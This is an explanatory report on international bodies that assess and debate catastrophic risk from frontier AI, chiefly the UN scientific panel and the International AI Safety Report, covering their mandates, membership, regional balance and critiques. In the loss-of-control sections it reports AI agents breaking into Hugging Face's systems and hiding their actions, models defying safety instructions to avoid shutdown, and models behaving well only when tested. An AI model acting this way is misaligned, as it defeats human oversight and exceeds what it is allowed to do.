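# Standing international bodies for assessing and debating catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and their regional balance

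## What these bodies are for and how they came about

Since 2023, governments have set up several lasting international bodies to assess or debate the gravest risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Two belong to the United Nations (UN): the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which has 40 expert members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly conference open to all 193 member states. Outside the UN, scientists write the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Newer bodies include a China-led organisation in Shanghai and a dialogue between the United States and China.

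None of these bodies can order a company to change or withhold a product. Any influence they have depends on what they find and who believes it, so who sits on them matters a good deal. When the UN General Assembly created the UN Panel, it required "balanced geographic representation". It is much less clear whether regional balance changes what a body finds, or whether the rules for agreeing a text matter more.

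### Three jobs

A standing mechanism is a body or process with a continuing mandate, regular meetings and a secretariat. The Global Dialogue qualifies because it meets every year and is run by a joint secretariat of four UN offices (United Nations, 2026). The special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026 does not, since it met once and issued a call. Standing mechanisms are not necessarily permanent. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the resolution behind the Panel and the Global Dialogue, gives the Panel's members a three-year term and leaves open whether either body continues. The Assembly may decide this during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

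A standing body can assess evidence, with experts judging what research shows about a risk and how certain the findings are. It can give governments a place to discuss the evidence and look for common ground. Or it can adopt rules that bind states or companies and check that they comply. The UN Panel assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue is a place for governments to deliberate. No worldwide body sets or enforces binding rules for the most capable AI systems.

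At the close of the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a shared framework that would include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The obstacle is US opposition. President Donald Trump has declared that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

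There is also a case for keeping risk assessment separate from rule-making. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. A body needs both to keep its authority. If the experts also wrote the rules, every government would have a reason to try to influence their findings.

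Assessment takes two forms. A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts on what existing research shows and how certain it is; the General Assembly gave the UN Panel this task. A commissioned assessment is one that a body orders on a specific question, with new testing or analysis where existing research is not enough. If nobody has run the relevant experiment, experts with a commission and a budget could try to fill a gap that experts limited to reviewing the literature could only report.

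UN bodies often work by consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no member, or almost none, objects. This gives one determined objector leverage over the wording and gives the other members a reason to settle for language that nobody minds. According to the UN General Assembly's record, member states adopted the August 2025 resolution without a vote.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about biology. A model that was at the frontier last year may be ordinary today, though it still has the same abilities. This makes frontier AI an awkward subject for a body that publishes once a year, because the systems its experts studied may no longer be the ones that worry people when the text appears.

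Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control over AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks into three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes biological and chemical weapons, and malfunctions include loss of control. Systemic risks include disruption to labour markets, which can be serious without being catastrophic in this sense.

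An example of misuse would be a person with no training in biology who follows a model's step-by-step advice, grows a dangerous pathogen and releases it. The AI system in this case does what its user wants.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used a real event to illustrate loss of control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel announced a brief on the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, named three conditions that were present together in the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability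 to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. People did stop the agents, and the harm was far from catastrophic. The incident is evidence that these conditions can occur together outside a laboratory, but it is little evidence of how often they will, and the Panel declined to predict a severe case.

### One finding under three risk frameworks

A risk framework is a set of choices about which harms count, what evidence is required and who bears the burden of proof. People rarely write these choices down. Two experts can accept the same numbers and still interpret them differently.

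In a hypothetical study, testers ask people with no training in biology to attempt a key laboratory step in making a pathogen. Five per cent succeed without help and 10 per cent succeed with advice from an AI model, but the sample is so small that the true difference might be zero.

Someone with a catastrophe-first framework focuses on the worst outcome the result allows. An epidemic could kill millions, so they think even a small added chance of one outweighs a lot of ordinary harm. Firmer evidence might come only after an attack, so they would require the developer to show that the model is safe before releasing it.

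Someone who puts present harms first would point out that the test injured nobody and that the difference may be noise, while AI already hurts people. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) mentions deepfake harassment, cyberattacks and links between flattering chatbots and severe mental-health harm. On this view, the burden of proof is on those who want money and attention for a speculative danger, because known victims need both now.

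Those who put development first start with what people lack. A model whose advice is good enough to help a novice with laboratory work would also help a public-health laboratory that has too few specialists, so withholding it may also lead to deaths. On this view, anyone who wants to restrict access must justify it, and the natural remedy is to help poorer countries test models and protect their own laboratories rather than decide for them what they may use.

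People mix these positions, and a government can hold one in Geneva and another at home, but public statements still differ in emphasis. When the UN Panel published its first report, Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, warned that on the present path humanity would fail to realise the technology's gains. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) includes both remarks, which are compatible. By contrast, Chinese President Xi Jinping presented the new Shanghai organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South (roughly, the developing countries), according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), which is close to a development-first case.

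Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that a body of government delegates and a body of independent experts would start from different priorities. The evidence is limited, because contributors chose to take part and "safety" can mean anything from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to an engineered epidemic.

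### Regional groups, and who a member speaks for

Regional balance is the distribution of a body's seats or authors among regions, which at the UN usually means five regional groups. The United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* lists 54 states in Africa, 54 in Asia-Pacific, 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 29 in Western Europe and Others, and 23 in Eastern Europe, 193 in total. The "Others" include Australia, Canada, Israel and New Zealand. Türkiye takes part in two groups and the United States formally belongs to none, but both count in the Western group for elections. *Self-designated regional groups at United Nations Headquarters* explains that the Asia-Pacific group also has a 55th member, Palestine, which does not count in elections because it is not a UN member state.

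States formed these groups to share out seats in UN bodies. According to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*, the groups formally exist for elections and ceremonies, though some also coordinate on substantive issues. States more often negotiate jointly through political blocs such as the Group of 77 and China, which includes around 130 developing countries from several regions.

A regionally balanced panel could give each regional group the same number of seats or allocate seats by the number of states in each group. On a 40-member panel, the first formula would give each of the five groups eight seats. The second would give Africa and Asia-Pacific about eleven each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Western Europe and Others six, and Eastern Europe five. Neither formula reflects where companies build frontier AI. According to the UN Panel, the United States has roughly 75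 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. China is also in the same regional group as very small states such as Tuvalu.

Members of these bodies also differ in whom they represent. A delegate speaks for a government, takes its instructions and can commit it or refuse to, while an expert serving in a personal capacity answers only for their own judgement. The UN Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan member brings knowledge of Kenya, and perhaps a sense of what matters there, but does not vote on behalf of its government. Members are not entirely separate from governments, however. Governments could nominate candidates, and the General Assembly, which is made up of governments, appointed all 40 members. A scientist paid by a ministry may also feel informal pressures.

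### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

The present bodies grew along two lines, one from a series of summits and one from the UN.

The AI summits began with a narrow focus on the risks of frontier AI. The British Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, announced the first one at the UN General Assembly in September 2023 (UN News, *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*, 2023). It took place at Bletchley Park that November and led to the Safety Report. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the public agencies that test advanced models. GZERO Media listed ten members that year.

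The UN started in the same year, 2023, with a much wider subject. Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended both a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology adopted in September 2024, and established them through the resolution of 26 August 2025. The resolution does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic risk. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of seven topics that states set for the Global Dialogue; others include capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. States excluded military AI.

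The General Assembly appointed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The members published their first findings on 1 July, and their central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to the page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*, the next report should inform debate by May 2027. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September.

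The UN co-hosted the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November, which brought the two lines closer together. Guterres wanted the new framework within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* points out that the hosts' declaration is a political appeal with no firm financial pledges. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

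### The bodies in late 2026

| Body | Convenor | Membership | Job | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Assess | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | All 193 member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Deliberate | Governance of non-military AI |
| Safety Report | UK government, after the Bletchley summit | Independent scientists, with advisers whom governments nominate | Assess | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
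| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Governments at the Seoul summit | Nine countries and the European Union (2024) | Assess, mainly through testing methods | Safety of advanced AI |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 29 founding states | Deliberate and cooperate | AI development, safety and governance |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | United States and China | Deliberate | Testing, human control and serious incidents |

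Many other new AI bodies have little to do with catastrophic risk. For example, the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and technology executives, made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

The US–China dialogue only just fits the definition of a standing mechanism. The two governments agreed to it in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before talks in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a direct channel for serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He later said that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but no written statement from the meeting mentions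 this. With so little in writing, it is hard to tell how much of this would last if either government's attitude changed.

The World AI Cooperation Organization is more formal. It has a founding agreement and a seat in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said that it had no Western and few African members. They were right about the West, but the full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* contains ten African states, along with twelve from Asia-Pacific, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. A car and technology site is a weak source for a treaty's membership, but its list includes every signatory that Xinhua named. Kenya is the only country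 on it that also belongs to the safety institutes' network, whose ten members include five Western states and the European Union.

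## How the UN scientific panel on AI works

The UN General Assembly set the UN Panel's powers, and most of its limits, in a four-page resolution adopted in August 2025 (A/RES/79/325). The panel's members have since written a preliminary report and a brief on a single incident. This short record is enough to show where the mandate helps and hinders their work.

### What the mandate allows

The Assembly asked the Panel for "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The members must give it one summary report a year, and they can add thematic briefs, shorter papers on one subject, when they think them necessary. Their work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can tell a government the likely results of a choice but not which choice to make. They present the annual report at the Global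 Dialogue, and the co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

The most important words in the Panel's mandate are "existing research". Its experts can synthesise this research by comparing studies, working out why two of them disagree and pointing to questions that nobody has studied. The mandate does not include running a laboratory trial with novices, testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities or paying someone else to do so. The Assembly gave the experts no right to enter a company or demand its records, and no research budget. The Secretary-General supports the Panel from existing UN resources, and donors may add voluntary contributions. The resolution does not explicitly ban original work, and the word "analysing" leaves some room for it, such as recalculating published data. But a member who wants a new experiment would in practice have to run it elsewhere and publish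 it before the Panel could use it.

The panel cannot order tests, which limits what it can learn about biological risk. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use engineered biological agents. It also found that the size of this risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood.

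For the same reason, one official remark about the report is misleading. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said in a press release of 1 July that the report's findings on who benefits from AI were "independently verified" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The members independently reviewed published studies but did not check the studies' results themselves.

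The Panel's scope excludes military AI, which creates an awkward boundary. Its members interpret the exclusion as covering malicious use of chemical and biological technology only where it concerns the military domain. The Panel can therefore consider a lone attacker who uses a model to make a pathogen, but not a state weapons programme that uses the same model.

Negotiators also removed AI's "capabilities" from the list of things for the panel to assess. The word was in the first draft, dated 19 March 2025, according to *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a paper from the University of Oxford. The final list has only opportunities, risks and impacts. The removal seems to have made little difference, since the preliminary report's first finding is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them.

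### Choosing forty people

The Assembly told Guterres to publish selection criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 names. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 for each seat, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Inquirer reports that, according to Guterres, three UN bodies independently reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's cultural and scientific organisation UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. All three now also provide staff for the Panel's secretariat.

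The first criterion for members was expertise in AI or a related field. Other criteria included an interdisciplinary perspective and a balance of regions and genders. Guterres also had to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, but he was free to reject them. He chose 19 women and 21 men, from all five regional groups. Their backgrounds include universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*.

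No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and nobody who works for the UN can serve. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The United States leads in computing power but has 5 per cent of the seats, the most any country can have.

The limit on employers is looser than it looks, because it applies to each company separately and not to the whole industry. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for the developing countries, counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology firm. The Panel lists only two members under the United States. The table of nationalities is therefore a poor guide to American or industry influence.

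Every candidate had to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Disclosure was already in the first draft, and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed it as a way to keep the Panel impartial. The rule would have been stronger if the Assembly had also required the declarations to be published and specified when a member with a conflict should step aside. The Assembly was stricter with donors, whose voluntary contributions must be made public.

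### How much say governments should have

Everyone in the negotiations wanted an independent panel but disagreed about what it should be independent of. Oweke writes that the developing countries wanted governments to keep a loose link to the Panel so they could give guidance on its administration and governance. The developing countries also wanted more say in nominating experts. Northern states fiercely opposed any channel for governments to influence the Panel's work.

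Oweke took part on one side, so his account is not neutral, but he describes his bloc's demand in modest terms and there was a real case for it. Governments that have helped to frame a question find it harder to dismiss the answer. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, gave another reason when she and Yoshua Bengio briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026. She said that countries of the Global South know what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). The northern objection was also reasonable, because a government that can give guidance on procedure may be able to use procedure to delay an unwelcome finding.

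The March draft provided for two bodies, an Expert Committee and an Advisory Committee, with the Secretary-General appointing the experts' two chairs. The Oxford paper suggested an advisory tier of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. The Assembly adopted none of this and created a single panel whose members elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments kept the right to nominate candidates, approve the list and question the co-chairs twice a year, an arrangement closer to the northern position.

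Governments broadly agreed that the panel's experts should be shielded from pressure by technology companies. Oweke argues that industry pays for much AI research, and that this favours commercial uses over work on the effects on society. He doubts that governments can shield the experts from the same pressure, because four of them come from large firms.

States were wary of the UN as well. Its agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations, and Oweke says they sometimes lobby governments in their own interest. He says member states did not want to hand the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on AI expertise from across the UN. The Office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The Panel says the secretariat supports but does not direct its scientific work.

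The negotiators left a larger gap in the rules of procedure. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for what Oweke calls "a vague resolution". It contains no rules for choosing evidence, reviewing drafts or settling disagreements, and no procedure for adopting them. Oweke concludes that the co-chairs and any vice-chairs have to work out the rules from scratch.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

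The resolution had passed without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments when Guterres's list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote.

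The US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate a technology that will shape economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer reports that the US also thought the selection of the Panel had not been transparent, and that it refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

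The criticism that the Panel is a regulator is weak, because it has no power to regulate anything. The complaint about how members were selected is stronger. Guterres published the selection criteria and the number of applicants, but outsiders can't tell from these why one applicant got a seat and another did not.

Ukraine abstained for a much narrower reason. Its representative supported the Panel but objected to one member, the expert Russia had nominated. He said this person's close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name and accept the other 39. Ukraine also joined the European Union's statement welcoming the Panel.

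At the meeting, China asked the experts to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The negotiators had not set procedures for writing reports, using evidence or handling differences of opinion, and the United Kingdom urged the experts to agree on these procedures and publish them.

### Three months to write a report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, when it elected Bengio and Ressa. It had to deliver a report by the start of July, and its members decided to make that report preliminary and publish the first full annual report in 2027.

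They divided the work among seven groups:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Bengio told the Assembly that members ranked the working groups and chose where they could contribute most. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no more say than other members. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, the members set up a small editorial group to make urgent decisions about the text, with at least one volunteer from each working group. In all, the Panel held more than 60 online meetings.

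Three staff from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the Panel on content. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. Outside scientists had little part in the work. Bengio said the Panel might later set up a mechanism for consulting outside experts.

### How a finding gets into the report

The preliminary report has four parts. The first explains what AI is and why it needs independent assessment. The second sets out eight findings that cut across subjects, including one on the concentration of AI development in a few firms. The third gives results from each of the seven working groups, and the fourth covers gaps in the evidence and next steps.

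The members did not include a formal rule for deciding when evidence is strong enough to use. They stated that they had full discretion over the content and that the text represents "a broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point. Bengio also said that the scientific literature contains a great deal and that the members wanted to highlight what matters for policy decisions. A finding therefore had to be put forward by a working group, matter for policy and be broadly accepted by the 40 members. It is unclear how many objections would have kept a finding out.

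Ressa told the Assembly that when so many scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She asked governments to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That description is right only if the claims that dropped out were mostly the more alarming ones. Seeking consensus would also remove a reassuring claim that a few members strongly disputed. Without a record of what the members left out, nobody outside the Panel can tell whether the omissions made the report more or less alarming.

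She also said that national differences had been easier to bridge than she expected, and that scientists from opposing countries had mostly reached the same conclusions. If so, nationality mattered less in the drafting than the fight over seats would suggest. But she has an obvious interest in saying this, and members would probably also have agreed easily if they had avoided the subjects that divide their governments.

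### Loss of control and misuse

The Panel's members wrote that the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents "grows significantly" as developers give AI systems more freedom to act, without saying how large the risk is. They based this on several kinds of evidence. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, which makes a good result weaker evidence of safety. The members added that AI reportedly writes 75 per cent of new code at AI developers. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would leave less time to solve the problem.

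The Panel put no probability on any of this. A laboratory demonstration proves that a behaviour is possible under the conditions the researchers set up, but it provides little evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The members can more easily defend their statement that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, because it concerns the state of engineering and anyone who had such a method could refute it by producing the method.

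The most detailed evidence on misuse concerns cyberattacks. The Panel described tests in which new models searched widely used software for weaknesses. Within weeks, one model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, security fixes rose from about 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after its engineers began using advanced models. The Panel's point was that the same skill helps both defenders, as at Mozilla, and attackers, who could use the same models to find the same flaws. It noted that developers had restricted access to these models for this reason.

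The evidence on biology is much thinner. The members listed pandemics caused by non-state actors among the areas where they could not draw confident conclusions. Loss of control is not on that list, but the members offered the list only as examples and did not grade their confidence in either finding. The omission therefore does not show that the Panel is surer about loss of control than about engineered pathogens.

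### Why there are no recommendations

The Panel recommends no law, treaty or threshold for withholding a model, because the Assembly told it not to prescribe policy. This rule lets governments with opposing policies accept the same finding without conceding their positions. It also keeps the Panel's experts from calling for licensing, which would have supported the US complaint that the UN wants to regulate AI.

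In practice the members came close to recommending policy. They called AI agents "a step change that demands action", wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and described a UN-based platform for talks among developers, governments and scientists as a promising option. These statements suggest a direction but don't specify which policy instruments to adopt. The Panel counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that few of them measure real-world effects. It did not rank them, and could hardly have produced a sound ranking from evidence that its members called thin.

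### The September brief as a test of speed

The Panel publishes thematic briefs to respond to events between annual reports. It released the first, on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. The known damage was limited. Scientific American reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models.

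*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises the Panel's conclusions and gives two readings of the event. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better security practice would help a great deal if only the first were true, but if the second is also true, safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

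The members concluded that stopping the agents this time did not guarantee that people can reliably control such systems. They added that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, so AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. For remedies, they looked at aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where operators report incidents, accept outside scrutiny and use several layers of protection. Qinghua Lu, a member who specialises in AI engineering, warned that these practices may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

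The Panel distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that the systems will stay controllable, which is a cautious position on the burden of proof. Some of the wording in the release is less careful. One incident, even with the wider research that the members cite, is a narrow basis for saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

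The brief succeeded on speed, giving governments an assessment within months instead of making them wait for the next annual report. To publish that quickly, the Panel released an unedited advance version, and Oweke points out that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The mandate also limited the brief, because it does not entitle members to question OpenAI's staff or obtain the agents' records. They depend on what companies and outside investigators choose to disclose.

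### The dispute over independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that readers have to take the Panel's independence on trust. They did not accuse any member of bias, and they wrote that they had no evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, sat on the UN advisory body that first recommended the Panel.

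The Panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the Umeå researchers say is rooted in technology-sector wealth. It gave no amounts or conditions, and the researchers are right that a list of names does not let anyone judge a donor's influence. The Panel's report also contains no declarations of members' interests. The researchers contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

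The critics also object to how the Panel handled disagreement. The members describe their task as documenting both consensus and dispute, yet they published a single agreed text. The critics overstate this a little by quoting the Panel as saying that "no member endorses every point", when it wrote that no member *is expected to*. The objection still holds, because a reader cannot see which points members disputed or what the other view was.

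The researchers also say the Panel relied heavily on evidence from AI developers and organisations close to them, after warning that AI companies largely design the safety tests of their own products. The preliminary report partly supports this criticism. Much of its account of cyber capabilities relies on material from Anthropic, whose model found the flaws, but its charts of overall progress use data from Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations that do not sell frontier models. The Panel had few alternatives because outsiders rarely get enough access to run such tests, but it could have marked which findings came from a company with a commercial interest.

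Tucker and colleagues are less convincing on priorities. They say that the Panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research interests of some prominent members, and said much less about the harms and inequalities of present systems. That may be true of the press coverage the co-chairs invited, but catastrophic risk takes up a small part of the Panel's text, which has long passages on neglected languages, child safety, deepfakes, jobs and unequal access. Tucker and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that the Panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so nobody can check whether the order reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

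They also say it is unclear whether governments can filter what the Panel publishes. Formally, the resolution includes no step at which states approve the text, and the members, as UN experts on mission, have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. In the September press release, two months after the criticism, the Panel repeated that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

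The Panel's other, earlier assurances were more personal. Ressa acknowledged in June that the members had felt the pull of governments and of a field largely funded by industry, but said they had "held the line". Bengio described the Panel as independent of any company, government or institution, "even the UN itself". Both may be right, but a sceptic in Washington or Kyiv cannot confirm this, which is the difficulty the Umeå group raised.

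The researchers propose several remedies that the Panel could adopt itself. It could publish its method and its threshold for consensus, release records of its discussions, and set out competing views with a stated level of confidence in each. Other remedies would need the UN or its member states, such as pooled funding, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and a firm separation between the scientists and the secretariat.

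If the Panel publishes minutes that name speakers, members whose governments punish dissent may speak less freely, which could make the Panel less independent. The researchers do not address this risk, but the Panel could avoid it by recording the arguments without attributing them. Publishing declarations of interest and written procedures poses no such problem, and the United Kingdom had already asked for the procedures on the day of the appointments. Oweke expects the decisions members make before their first annual report to determine whether the Panel can serve as the evidence base for AI governance worldwide.

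## How the International AI Safety Report works

The first version of the International AI Safety Report came out almost two years before the UN Panel met. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on the text, and governments advise him but cannot block or rewrite a sentence. The UN Panel's 40 members, by contrast, have to agree on their text.

### From commission to finished text

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to support an independent international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to a letter to Parliament from Britain's science ministry, DSIT. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. The UN's climate science panel inspired the report, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) from Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

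The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, published in February 2024, sets out the working rules. The chair picks the writers and a group of senior advisers, and makes the final decision on scope and content, including the wording. A secretariat organises the work, collects comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. Each participating country nominates one person to the panel.

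According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate, and no government or company had to approve the result.

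Companies had no part in the interim version of May 2024. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that he had left them out to avoid conflicts of interest but now wanted their evidence because they do much of the relevant research. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The report's references mark with an asterisk any work that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at one. The asterisks let readers see where a claim depends on a company's own account, but they do not remove the problem that critics raised about the UN Panel, which was its reliance on developers' evidence.

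Regional balance comes into this process late. Nearly all of the 33 writers named in the 2026 edition work in North America or Europe. One is at the Beijing-based Concordia AI, and none lists an institution in Africa or Latin America. The Expert Advisory Panel is more mixed. Of its 29 countries, 13 belong to the UN's Western Europe and Others group, nine to Asia-Pacific, three to Africa, three to Latin America and the Caribbean, and one to Eastern Europe. The Western group has 45 per cent of the country nominees but 15 per cent of UN member states. These proportions follow from the UK's guest list for Bletchley and were not designed for a scientific assessment.

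### What happens to an objection

The chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus among the government nominees. If they fail, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The interim report's appendix of differing views has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and could suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever people did, which might make policymakers take the report less seriously. He also objected that the report left out human rights assessments, which he wanted developers to carry out before building and releasing AI systems. For future editions, he asked for more on education, democracy and the supply of reliable information.

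Seoighe's objections did not change the final text enough to satisfy him, but readers can see what he objected to and why. The UN Panel's preliminary report has no comparable record of dissent. The other nominees to the International AI Safety Report, more than 30 of them, recorded no objections. They may have agreed with the text or thought a note in an appendix was not worth the trouble.

It is also unclear whether the procedure for noting members' dissent still applies. The UK wrote the detailed rules for the first report only, and the contents list of the 2026 edition has no section for differing views. But the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, updated in July 2025, still said that members could have their dissent noted.

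Disagreement among scientists in general belongs in the main text, because the rules require the writers to explain where experts disagree and why. In 2024 they wrote that people who disagree about AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control often differ on whether society will take effective precautions in time and on how fast AI will advance. This is more useful than only reporting that experts disagree, because it identifies what each side would have to be right about.

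### What the report covers

The Safety Report is about general-purpose AI. Within its three classes of risk, the 2026 edition examines eight subjects:

- malicious use: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control
- systemic risks: effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions

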